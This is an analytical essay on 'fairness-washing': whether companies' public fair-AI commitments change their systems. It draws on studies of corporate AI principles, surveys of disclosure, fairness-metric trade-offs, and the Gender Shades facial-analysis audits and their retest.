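# Fairness-washing: do companies' fair-AI commitments change their systems or only their image?

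## What fairness-washing means and how it could be shown

Fairness-washing is gaining credit for a commitment to fair artificial intelligence (AI) without a matching change in systems or decisions. A fairness commitment is any public promise by a company that its AI will treat groups of people fairly. Some of these promises are very broad. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) quotes "AI systems should treat all people fairly" from the AI principles that the large technology companies publish to state the values their AI work should follow. Others concern a single product, such as a hiring program whose maker says it gives men and women the same chance.

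The promises address a real worry, because employers, lenders and police forces use software to score people, and software that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudice in them. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) uses university admissions as an example. If administrators undervalued women for years, a system trained on their decisions will probably undervalue women too. The people at risk usually belong to a protected group, meaning a group that the law protects from discrimination based on a shared trait, such as sex or race.

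Fairness-washing is an accusation, and a critic who makes it has to show both that the company gained something from its promise of fair AI and that its systems stayed much the same. A critic can easily show one of these and assume the other.

### From greenwashing to machinewashing

The term "fairness-washing" comes from "greenwashing". According to *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022), the biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake without mentioning the savings on laundry. Reusing towels does save water, but Westerveld objected to the hidden motive. Later definitions focus on false impressions instead. According to the Erb Institute's *Are companies' ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?*, the business scholars Lyon and Montgomery defined greenwashing in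 2015 as communication that leaves people with "overly positive beliefs" about an organisation's environmental record. Critics of AI companies object to both hidden motives and false impressions, but don't always separate the two.

The term "ethics washing", for the same charge about ethical commitments in general, appeared in 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits it to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner argued that companies and governments had both taken up ethics as an easy alternative to law. He describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for this.

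A year later the charge came from Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. By his count, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies and four were philosophers. His task was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that should not be allowed. According to Green, industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had them removed. In the op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the outcome ethical whitewashing. He saw it as a way to delay regulation. As AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* puts it, the longer the ethical debate lasts, the later any law will disrupt a company's business.

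This account comes from a participant who lost an argument, and other evidence complicates it. AlgorithmWatch also reports that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if a passage on long-term risks stayed in, so companies were not alone in trimming the text. Metzinger, in the version that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried as *Expert commentary*, was not proud of the guidelines but still thought they were the best in the world. The Commission proposed a binding AI Act in 2021. If industry was trying to delay regulation, it may have gained about two years, though nobody can say when the proposal would have come otherwise.

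Researchers from the MIT Media Lab used the related term "machinewashing" in a 2019 *Boston Globe* article for publicity that creates "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". Seele and Schultz developed it into an academic concept. They credit Wagner with coining the term, but in his chapter he writes only of "ethics-washing". They define machinewashing as a strategy of misleading behaviour about ethical AI, through words, pictures, omissions or the algorithm itself, and add that companies may also use it to lobby covertly and prevent stricter regulation.

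Metzinger includes intention in his definition, as do Seele and Schultz in theirs. The definition of fairness-washing at the start of this section leaves it out because outsiders can sometimes measure what a system does but can hardly ever determine what a board of directors intended. Computer scientists also use a similar word, "fairwashing", for giving an unfair model a fair-looking explanation.

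### Why an empty promise can pay

One can expect some fairness-washing without thinking badly of companies, because a reputation for fairness is valuable, promises are easy to make, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has kept them.

The gains go beyond sales. Seele and Schultz list reputation, an edge over competitors, appeal to employees, and weaker regulation. Investors also have reason to care. Green notes that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft have both warned in filings to the US securities regulator that products people consider unethical could hurt them financially. Employees can be demanding too, and Google gave up an outside ethics council in 2019 after its staff protested. Green also cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley which found that speakers at ethics events there routinely presented ethics as the self-regulation needed to stave off government rules.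 A company could benefit from weaker regulation even if no customer noticed its promise. Gatti, Conti and Seele describe the underlying problem for environmental claims in *A Comprehensive Guide to Greenwashing Phenomena, Contexts, and Trends*: green communication can improve a firm's reputation and performance whatever its real conduct.

A promise to be fair takes a few meetings to make and is too general to rule anything out. Green's survey of the field found that ethics boards and principles inside companies lack the authority to veto a project, and that computing's professional bodies have no serious way to punish members who break their codes. The Silicon Valley ethnography describes the reforms companies look for as practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". Such reforms are real, but companies pick them because they take little effort.

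Fairness claims are also hard to check. An applicant rejected by a hiring program sees only her own rejection, not the rates at which the program rejects women and men, and the code and data belong to the company. Even an investigator with full access would need to know each applicant's sex or ethnicity, and Buyl and De Bie report that people often hesitate to share such data because they doubt it will be used to their benefit. Seele and Schultz point out that the system being tested may change with the next software update, and that algorithmic bias is often not apparent at first glance. They note that an oil spill draws much more attention than a privacy leak from a faulty AI system. In 2022, they found that AI still had few watchdog organisations like those that police environmental claims.

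Under these conditions, sociologists of organisations would expect decoupling, where an organisation keeps a formal policy or office that has little influence on its work. The idea comes from neo-institutional theory, which explains much of what organisations do by their need to look legitimate. Forliano and colleagues (2025) stress that decoupling can happen "whether intentionally or not". A company might set up an office for responsible AI (the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability) and never give it a say over product launches.

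In a subtler form of fairness-washing, a company does what it announced, but the activity has little effect on the goal. *Type I and II Greenwashing* (Feix, Gruban and De Fauconberg, 2024) extends the critique of corporate communication to this "means-ends decoupling". In AI, a company might send every engineer on a fairness course while its hiring scores stay as lopsided as before. An auditor who checked only whether the promised activities took place would pass the company.

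A sincere company's way out is a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because an insincere company would find it too expensive to copy. Let B be what a company gains when people believe in its commitment, c<sub>s</sub> the cost of the signal to a sincere company and c<sub>i</sub> its cost to an insincere one. The signal separates the two only if

c<sub>s</sub> < B < c<sub>i</sub>

Publishing a principle is easy for sincere and insincere companies alike, so both do it and the public learns nothing from it. An expensive advertising campaign is no more informative, because both would pay the same price. An independent audit, in which people whom the company neither pays nor controls test its system, can help distinguish them. A company whose system is fair loses some staff time, while one whose system discriminates risks public exposure. Refusing an audit doesn't show that a company is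 insincere, though, since its lawyers may fear what a plaintiff would do with the results.

### Separating motive from effect

A LinkedIn engineer quoted by Green argued that a very biased product limits its own growth because it caters to one population. If that is right, a company could fix its system purely for profit, and the people the system scores would still be better off. A devoted team can also spend a year on a fix that makes no difference, while the company is praised for it. The following table therefore sorts cases not by motive but by two things that leave evidence.

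| | Systems or decisions changed | Systems or decisions stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The company gained an advantage** | Change that pays | Fairness-washing |
| **The company gained no advantage** | Change without credit | Empty promise |

Only the upper right cell, where a company is rewarded for a commitment that didn't change its systems, is fairness-washing. An empty promise that earned no reward doesn't count, though the company may have been just as dishonest. A real change that benefits the company doesn't count either, though its motives may have been cynical.

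Real cases will often fit more than one column. A company that fixes one product and takes credit for fixing ten has changed something, but it hasn't earned the credit for the other nine. This is why the definition refers to a *matching* change.

### Two reasons for caution

An argument from research on corporate social responsibility (companies' voluntary good works, including environmental promises) suggests that successful washing is rarer than the talk about it implies. It requires five conditions to hold together: people want responsible conduct enough to reward it, they hear about the company's promise, they take it at face value, the company fails to keep it, and nobody they listen to checks. If each condition held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 17% (0.7⁵). Some of the conditions also look doubtful. Consumers say in surveys that they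 want responsible companies but are reluctant to pay much more for their products, many employees do not know about their own employer's programmes, and distrust of corporate claims is common.

The 17% is only an illustration, because a company that expects a check is more likely to keep its word, so the conditions are surely not independent. The argument also applies mainly to consumers. Legislators, large investors and sought-after engineers are smaller and more attentive audiences, and AI companies court all of them. Scrutiny has not obviously ended greenwashing either. Lyon and Montgomery predicted in 2015 that it would end, but according to the Erb Institute they have since called it "more virulent than ever", which is an expert judgement rather than a count of cases. Still, the argument means that a critic cannot infer from a promise alone that it persuaded anybody.

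In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) worries about a different mistake, which she calls "ethics bashing". This means dismissing all moral inquiry because companies misuse the word "ethics", for instance by treating ethics as a weak rival to law or justice. She replies that people who criticize ethics washing are making a moral objection, so they are already doing ethics and may as well do it properly. Laws also embody moral commitments that someone has to argue for.

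In the longer 2021 version, Bietti concludes that many corporate ethics programmes remain a façade, though there are "no doubt exceptions". To find the exceptions, she looks at whether the people who do the work may question what their employer requires, rather than at intentions. If a team may correct a facial recognition system that misidentifies black people more often than white people, but may not ask whether the police should have such a system at all, Bietti thinks its work lacks much of the value it could have had. Her standard is stricter than the table's, which counts a corrected error rate as a changed system if that is what the company promised. Both standards are useful, but a critic who switches between them can find any company guilty of fairness-washing. And if critics scorn every commitment equally, companies have less reason to make real ones.

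### Choosing the measure that passes

Even a truthful report can mislead, because there are many ways to measure fairness. Buyl and De Bie cite a 2018 survey that lists 20 definitions for yes-or-no decisions alone. Two of the most common are demographic parity, which holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, and equal opportunity, which holds when *qualified* people in each group receive it at the same rate.

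Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 60 qualified in the first group and 30 in the second. A model accepts 30 applicants from each group, all of them qualified.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Accepted, all qualified | 30 | 30 |
| Share of all applicants accepted | 30% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants accepted | 50% | 100% |

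Demographic parity holds exactly, but equal opportunity fails badly, because qualified people in the first group have a 50% chance of getting in while those in the second are certain to. The company can truthfully report only the measure it passes.

The trick also works in reverse. If the same 60 places go to two thirds of the qualified people in each group, 40 go to the first group and 20 to the second. Equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates are 40% and 20%, so the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often) is 0.5.

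An honest company generally can't avoid the choice by satisfying every fairness measure. Equalised odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, requires the model to accept qualified people at the same rate t in both groups and unqualified people at the same rate f in both groups. The first group's acceptance rate is then 0.6t + 0.4f and the second's is 0.3t + 0.7f. Demographic parity requires these two rates to be equal, so 0.3t = 0.3f and therefore t = f. The model would have to accept unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless. Buyl and De Bie state the general result that when the share of qualified people differs between groups, demographic parity (which they call statistical parity) and equalised odds can both hold only in trivial cases.

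A failed measure does not prove fairness-washing, because every company fails some measure and each measure is defensible in some setting. It is more suspicious when a company picks its measure after seeing the results, or does not say which one it used. Buyl and De Bie borrow the term "ethics-shopping" for companies that promote whichever reading of fairness suits their existing goals, and they show that this can happen in other decisions besides the choice of measure. Someone also has to decide who counts as "qualified", perhaps from past decisions that were themselves biased, and which groups to compare. The choice of groups matters because a system can treat women and men equally, and darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people equally, while accepting darker-skinned women less often than darker-skinned men.

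### Four questions for judging a case

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. They include independent oversight from outside, openness about how decisions came about, and a plain statement of what happens when the framework and the law conflict. His criteria suit a framework on paper. For a company that has made its promise and had time to keep it, four questions do more of the work:

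1. *What did the company gain?* It might be customers, recruits, investment or a gentler law. If there is no sign of any gain, the worst one can allege is an empty promise.
2. *What did it give up?* Revenue, secrecy and control over its own system all count. A sacrifice that an insincere company would not have made is good evidence of commitment, though a committed company can still fail.
3. *Was it obliged to act?* A change that a court or a statute forced on the company is as real as any other for the people it affects, but it says little about what voluntary promises achieve.
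4. *Did an outcome measured by outsiders change?* This separates the two columns of the table, so it carries the most weight. Ideally the outsiders settled on their measure before they saw the numbers. In many cases no outsider has measured anything, and then neither the company's claim nor the charge against it has been shown.

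## Why companies publish AI principles: studies of thousands of firms

Ahmed and Jia (2024) found AI principles at only about one in seventy firms that work with AI, although such principles are easy to write. Their study, *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, covered 8,734 firms that held a US patent in AI or had posted at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles, accepting only official pages in English, and found 125 sets, dating from 2018 to 2022. Most of the 8,734 firms were private companies and start-ups that did little or no AI research, whereas 86 of the 125 with principles were publicly traded.

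The principles are also much alike. Ahmed and Jia analyzed the text of the listed firms' principles and kept finding the same themes, mainly privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. A statement that would fit any company reveals little about the one that published it. One explanation, from an adviser quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, is that companies "define principles based on what they're already doing."

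AI principles can be expensive. Ahmed and Jia note that a company may have to hire staff, delay launches and refuse business. In 2018, for example, Google cited its new principles when it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. A company that accepts such risks presumably expects something in return.

### Competing for researchers

Ahmed and Jia think companies publish AI principles to attract recruits. Training an AI researcher to doctoral level takes five or six years, so supply can't keep up with demand. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. These specialists can bargain for more than money, and many care how companies use their work. The chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company, said that some of his favourite employees had left over its contract with the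 US immigration enforcement agency. A company that depends on such people has a reason to publish principles even if its customers never read them.

To test this, Ahmed and Jia counted each firm's ads for AI jobs that required a doctorate and checked whether firms with more of these ads were more likely to have AI principles. They controlled for industry, number of employees, revenue and research spending. They tested several other characteristics the same way. In the table, the p-value is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed.

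| Characteristic of the firm | Change in the odds of having principles, per unit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for AI researchers | 22% higher | 0.004 |
| Advertisements for deep-learning researchers | 22% higher | 0.016 |
| Advertisements for other AI researchers | no clear link | 0.576 |
| Papers written with university researchers | 28% higher | below 0.001 |
| Recruits with doctorates from universities strong in responsible AI | 19% higher | 0.083 |
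| AI patents | no clear link | above 0.1 |

Odds 22% higher mean about three more firms with AI principles in every thousand. The odds are the number of firms that have principles divided by the number that don't, which for the whole group is 125 divided by 8,609, or 0.0145. Odds 22% higher are 0.0177, which correspond to a share of about 1.74% of firms instead of 1.43%.

Ahmed and Jia took logarithms of their counts, so a one-unit increase means the number of advertisements is multiplied by some factor, not that a firm posted one more advertisement. The size of that factor is unclear, because the highest value in their data is 17.1, which on a natural-logarithm scale would mean about 27 million advertisements a year from a single firm. Their figures are better evidence of which characteristics go with principles than of how much each one matters.

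The pattern suggests that companies publish principles to help recruit researchers. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, had the worst shortage of researchers, and advertising for deep-learning researchers is associated with publishing principles, while advertising for other AI researchers isn't. If companies published principles just because they worked on AI, those with many AI patents should have them too. The links with universities also fit, because most of the debate on responsible AI takes place there and researchers could bring demands for it to the companies that hire them. But the link with doctoral training is weak and would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

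These findings don't prove that companies publish principles to recruit. The estimates come from only 496 listed firms with full financial records, and hiring needs were not randomly assigned. Doing AI research might instead make firms more aware of the harm AI can do, but Ahmed and Jia report that research output no longer mattered once they accounted for demand for deep-learning researchers. It is harder to rule out that companies hiring many of these researchers also build the products that worry journalists and legislators, and publish principles for that audience.

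Their data also don't show whether the principles attracted any recruits, and a small survey gives some reason to doubt that they did. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), computer science students in Canada and the United States ranked what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01, although all the students attended institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. The survey had 129 responses, mostly from people finishing or just out of a first degree, who can't be as choosy as a sought-after researcher with a doctorate. Still, it suggests that principles would sway at most a small group of recruits.

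If Ahmed and Jia are right about the motive, this small group is risky to deceive. A customer may never learn whether a company tests its models for bias, but a researcher who joins the company can find out within months and leave. That could push companies to keep their promises. But Ahmed and Jia recorded only whether a firm had published principles, so their results can't show whether any firm acted on them.

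### Pressure from critics and pressure from rivals

In *Doing versus Saying* (2024), Bughin, a management professor and former senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, studied how far large companies around the world had put responsible AI into operation. He found that only a small minority had done so extensively. Social pressure was linked more to designing policies, which he calls "saying", than to implementing them, while competitive pressure was linked more to implementation.

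In Bughin's data, companies that felt pressure from rivals did more to put AI principles into practice, while pressure from society was associated with publishing them. This complicates a simple account of fairness-washing, in which companies compete for a good reputation and the easiest way to get one is to publish something. If that account were right, competition would lead companies to publish plenty of principles but do little to apply them.

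Bughin's finding need not contradict Ahmed and Jia's, because competition for researchers may reward public statements while competition for customers may reward actual practices. A candidate for a research job sees a company's public statements before signing a contract, so a statement may be enough to get her attention. A bank that buys a lending program relies on its decisions every day, so a vendor that can show how the program was tested has a selling point over its rivals. This mechanism is a guess, since Bughin reports a correlation.

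In *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (Network Readiness Index, 2023), Bughin described what is probably the same survey, conducted with a consultancy and covering more than 1,500 companies in ten major countries. About 80% had started on some form of trustworthy AI, but the average company used only four of the ten practices he listed, and 2% used all ten. High-tech companies were no further ahead. Around 30% of companies called putting trustworthy AI into practice a top priority, often to catch up with their peers, which agrees with the result on competition.

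Bughin found that companies with good data, sound AI systems and skilled staff got further in moving from designing policies to applying them widely. Some companies that fall short of their commitments may therefore be sincere but unable to carry them out. Bughin counted practices rather than their results, so his survey could not detect means-ends decoupling, in which companies carry out practices that don't achieve their intended goals.

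### What companies disclose about their processes

The largest dataset on the gap comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, a project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. For their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the project's staff collected annual reports, policies and web pages from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. They favoured large companies and industries where AI poses greater risks to workers.

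| What the company discloses | Share of the 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for governing AI | 31% |
| Any kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| Adherence to a named governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Controls to reduce bias | 9% |
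| Assessments of effects on human rights | 7% |
| An outside ethics advisory board | 0.8% |

The share of companies falls as the items get closer to daily work. The row on bias is the most informative for fairness, because almost every set of principles mentions bias but only one company in eleven discloses any control for it. Of the companies that do, 2% name a third-party audit, which is roughly five companies out of 2,972.

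An AI strategy may be only about cutting costs, so counting strategies doesn't show how common principles are. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) gives a better idea. Fowler, who directs the foundation's work on responsible business, drew on a separate analysis of 1,000 companies. Of these, 48% had an AI strategy or guidelines, and 71% of those included principles with words such as "ethical", "safe" or "trustworthy". About a third of the companies therefore had principles, far more than Ahmed and Jia's 1.4%. The main reason is probably that Ahmed and Jia included thousands of small firms, looked for a dedicated statement, and ended their search in 2023. Fowler also found that only 41% of the companies with a strategy made their AI policies accessible to employees or asked them to acknowledge the policies, and engineers can hardly follow policies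 they have never seen.

These figures measure disclosure, however, and as Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO put it, a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". The project used a language model to read the documents and told it to record a practice only where the text stated it clearly, so a blank means that the model found no clear statement. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. A company with a blank entry may have no controls against bias, or it may test all its own models without disclosing it.

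Bughin's survey probably overstates what companies do, since executives have reason to call a pilot project a practice. A search of public documents, on the other hand, misses work that companies haven't disclosed. Bughin's average of four practices out of ten and the foundation's 9% for bias controls measure different things, but the true extent of such work plausibly lies between what companies publish and what their executives report. A missing disclosure is a reason to withhold credit for a company's principles, but it doesn't prove fairness-washing.

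Some commitments that look voluntary are also legally required. Among the companies that name a framework, 53% cite the European Union's AI Act, although nearly half of these operate outside the EU. The Act binds foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. Adherence to the Act is legal compliance, so it is little evidence of what a company would have done without the law.

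### Does responsibility pay?

Many people in business say that responsible AI makes companies more successful. If they are right, companies have a selfish reason to practise it, and fairness-washing is a poor strategy. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*. They searched 2,452 transcripts of earnings calls, the regular calls in which executives discuss results with investors, from companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms between 2011 and 2021. They used 480 keywords to identify whether executives had mentioned the responsible use of AI, then compared the companies' patents in the following year.

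Companies whose executives had talked about responsible AI obtained almost twice as many patents as other companies, after adjusting for size, age, profitability, research spending and board composition. The difference shrank to about 18% when Xiong and colleagues reweighted the sample to make the two groups more alike, so much of the original gap apparently reflected other differences between the companies. The researchers describe their results as associations that are consistent with an effect but don't prove it.

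Xiong and colleagues split responsible AI into five themes. They found that talk of explaining AI decisions and of protecting human autonomy was associated with more patents, while talk of "justice", their term for fairness, was associated with about 37% fewer. The evidence for the fairness result is weak (p below 0.1), but it does not support the idea that fairness in particular benefits companies. The researchers suggest that fairness work diverts engineers to audits and makes managers more cautious. Another possible explanation is that executives bring up fairness with investors mainly when something has gone wrong.

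They also conclude that steady attention to responsible AI works better than a burst of it. But they measure steadiness with a standard deviation, which rises as attention becomes less steady, so their positive result seems to suggest that bursts work better.

The lead researcher's university announced the study under the title *Westminster research finds that companies prioritising ethics in AI are more productive* (University of Westminster, 2026). Xiong and colleagues had measured the number and value of patents, not productivity, and the announcement leaves out their result on fairness. An accurate summary would also need to include the caveat that mentioning responsible AI on an earnings call is only a statement, which a company could repeat every quarter without changing a model.

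Consultancies make larger claims on weaker evidence. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) reported a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY in which 81% of respondents said their company had improved innovation and 54% said revenue growth had risen. The respondents were 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at their companies, so they were assessing their own work. On its website, EY tells business leaders that they can raise their returns by going further with responsible AI. BCG, another consultancy, found that nearly half of companies had not yet adopted the more substantive parts of responsible AI. Both findings may be right, but both firms sell advice on the subject and benefit if clients believe them.

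Bughin, who also worked with a consultancy, compared the top tenth of companies with the 30% that had yet to implement trustworthy AI. He found no visible correlation between responsible practices and returns on AI, a result less helpful to the consulting business. The top tenth did spend more on AI and use it in more ways.

### Whether customers and investors reward fairness

Experiments can show more directly whether anyone rewards a promise, but the closest ones test promises about things other than fairness. In *AI-washing* (2025), researchers told about 400 people what a company said about its use of AI and what it actually did. People who learned that a company had falsely denied using AI rated it 2.12 on average, compared with 3.39 for a company whose denial was true. Falsely claiming to use AI did no comparable damage, since people were about as willing to buy from a company that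 did this (2.22) as from one that really used AI (2.04).

This result is weak evidence that customers forgive empty promises. Customers who read about the company that was honest about using AI were already reluctant to buy, so the company that made empty claims had little goodwill to lose. Treating people fairly is also a virtue in a way that using AI isn't, so a company caught lying about fairness might well suffer more.

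People will pay for a promise they can believe. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and those who used the service were willing to pay more than the label was worth to them. The researchers point out that the guarantee was perfect and that real-world labels may not match it. A further difficulty with fairness is that the people with most reason to pay for it often aren't the buyers. A data leak hurts the customer who bought the service, whereas a biased hiring program is bought by an employer and hurts applicants.

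The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) describes a coalition of investors and civil society groups that meets selected technology companies and presses them for stronger policies and disclosure on ethical AI. Ten investors who together manage $1.2 trillion support the AI Company Data Initiative. Fowler notes that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting a material risk from AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. All this gives companies a reason to write policies, but it doesn't show that investors pay more for shares in companies with fairer systems. Investors who ask for a policy may be satisfied with one even if the company's systems don't change.

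### How fairness arguments affect managers

A company can also gain by avoiding trouble. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) tested how arguments about fairness change managers' decisions. In January 2020, its two online studies each recruited about 500 US adults with management experience. Every participant read two business cases, one about a technology company considering AI for hiring and one about lenders considering it for loans. At the end of each case, participants learned that the algorithm treated men and women, or people of different races, unequally.

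Cowgill and colleagues took the figures from real research in which the algorithm reduced the disparities produced by the existing human process. They showed this comparison to a third of the participants, let another third click to see it, and didn't mention it to the rest.

In the first study, participants also read either one of two published opinion pieces or nothing before the second case. One piece argued that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. The other argued that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with reading nothing.

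| | "Bias is inescapable" | "Compare it with humans" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to adopt the AI | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Expected likelihood of lawsuits or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| Expected damage from them | +0.06 | −0.14 |

The effects are modest, but they came from reading a single article. Managers who had read that bias is inescapable remained less willing to adopt the AI even when they imagined six months of engineering work on the problem. They were also less likely to compare the algorithm with the human process.

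The second study varied how an expert's report was presented. Some participants read it in plain words from a sociologist, while others read the same argument from a physicist, with added mathematical notation and the typeface of a scientific paper. The scientific presentation lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by 0.27 when it was favourable. Mathematics appears to make criticism of AI more persuasive by about as much as it does praise, though critics of AI companies often complain that it makes bias look objective.

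The participants made hypothetical choices, and fewer than half said that they made or might make such decisions at work. Cowgill and colleagues found that giving up the AI was associated with fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, and they point out that human decisions are harder to audit than an algorithm's. If real managers react the same way, fairness campaigns may lead a company to scrap a biased hiring program. The company may then win praise and lower its risk of being sued while its recruiters go on treating applicants less equally than the program did.

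## Facial analysis software after public tests for bias

Fear of bad publicity discouraged managers from using AI in Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz's experiments, but it can also push a company to fix a product. There is unusually good evidence of this for facial analysis software, because researchers measured the same companies' products before and after publishing their error rates.

Facial analysis means estimating something about a person, such as sex, age or mood, from a photograph. Face recognition, a different task, compares photographs to identify a person. In 2017 IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, offered online services that labelled faces as male or female. Other companies could build these services into their own apps, and any errors would carry over.

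### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three services on faces underrepresented in the usual test sets. About 80% of the people in one well-known set and 86% in another had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first. A program could fail on most of these women and still have excellent overall accuracy.

The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Together these countries have a wide range of skin colours, and all have many women in parliament. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through each service. The table shows the share of faces that each service labelled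 with the wrong sex.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to its error rate for lighter-skinned men. Yet the companies could truthfully have advertised overall accuracies of 88% to 94%. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the company.

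The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of consistent quality and showed people of many skin types. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and no one else.

Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. These features, rather than skin colour itself, may cause the errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites experiments in which skin type alone had a minimal effect. Knowing the cause may help engineers fix the software, but it does not by itself help the women the software misclassifies as men.

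The test was independent of IBM and Megvii, but not strictly of Microsoft, which employed Gebru at the time. Microsoft came out best overall, but the results were still unfavourable to the company because its service failed on one in five darker-skinned women.

### The retest

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before they tell the public. In December 2017 they sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii with the company names removed. The *New York Times* published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

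In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to the police, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
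| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies cut their errors on darker-skinned women by at least half, and two nearly eliminated them on this test. Accuracy for lighter-skinned men barely improved because it was already almost perfect. Nobody had to accept worse service to make the software fairer, and each company ended up with a more accurate product to sell. This is the kind of profitable change described in the first section.

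The two added companies, Amazon and Kairos, had results in August 2018 much like those of the named companies in May 2017. This is evidence that publicity contributed to the named companies' improvement, because if new techniques had been improving every company's software at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the study named several competitors at once, since none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem.

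The comparison group had only two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and the researchers picked them for particular reasons. Nobody had tested either in 2017, so Amazon may have improved a great deal from an even worse start. Kairos is an example of how a company's public statements can be a poor guide to its product. Its founder had responded to the study with concern and spoken of a personal connection to the issue as a minority founder, but his product still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

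The named companies might also have tuned their software to this one test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not given them the portraits, but their paper contained enough information to reassemble the set. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge the risk and recommend testing on other balanced sets of faces.

IBM improved its software, but it claimed a larger improvement than outsiders found. In its own imitation of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer who used the software that way would see fewer errors but also get fewer answers, and *Gender Shades* had found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women.

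Amazon attacked the researchers' methods, objecting among other things that guessing someone's sex is not face recognition, the task for which the police wanted its software. That objection was correct, and it limits what the case can show, because a company may fix the task that outsiders tested and leave the others alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms for its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

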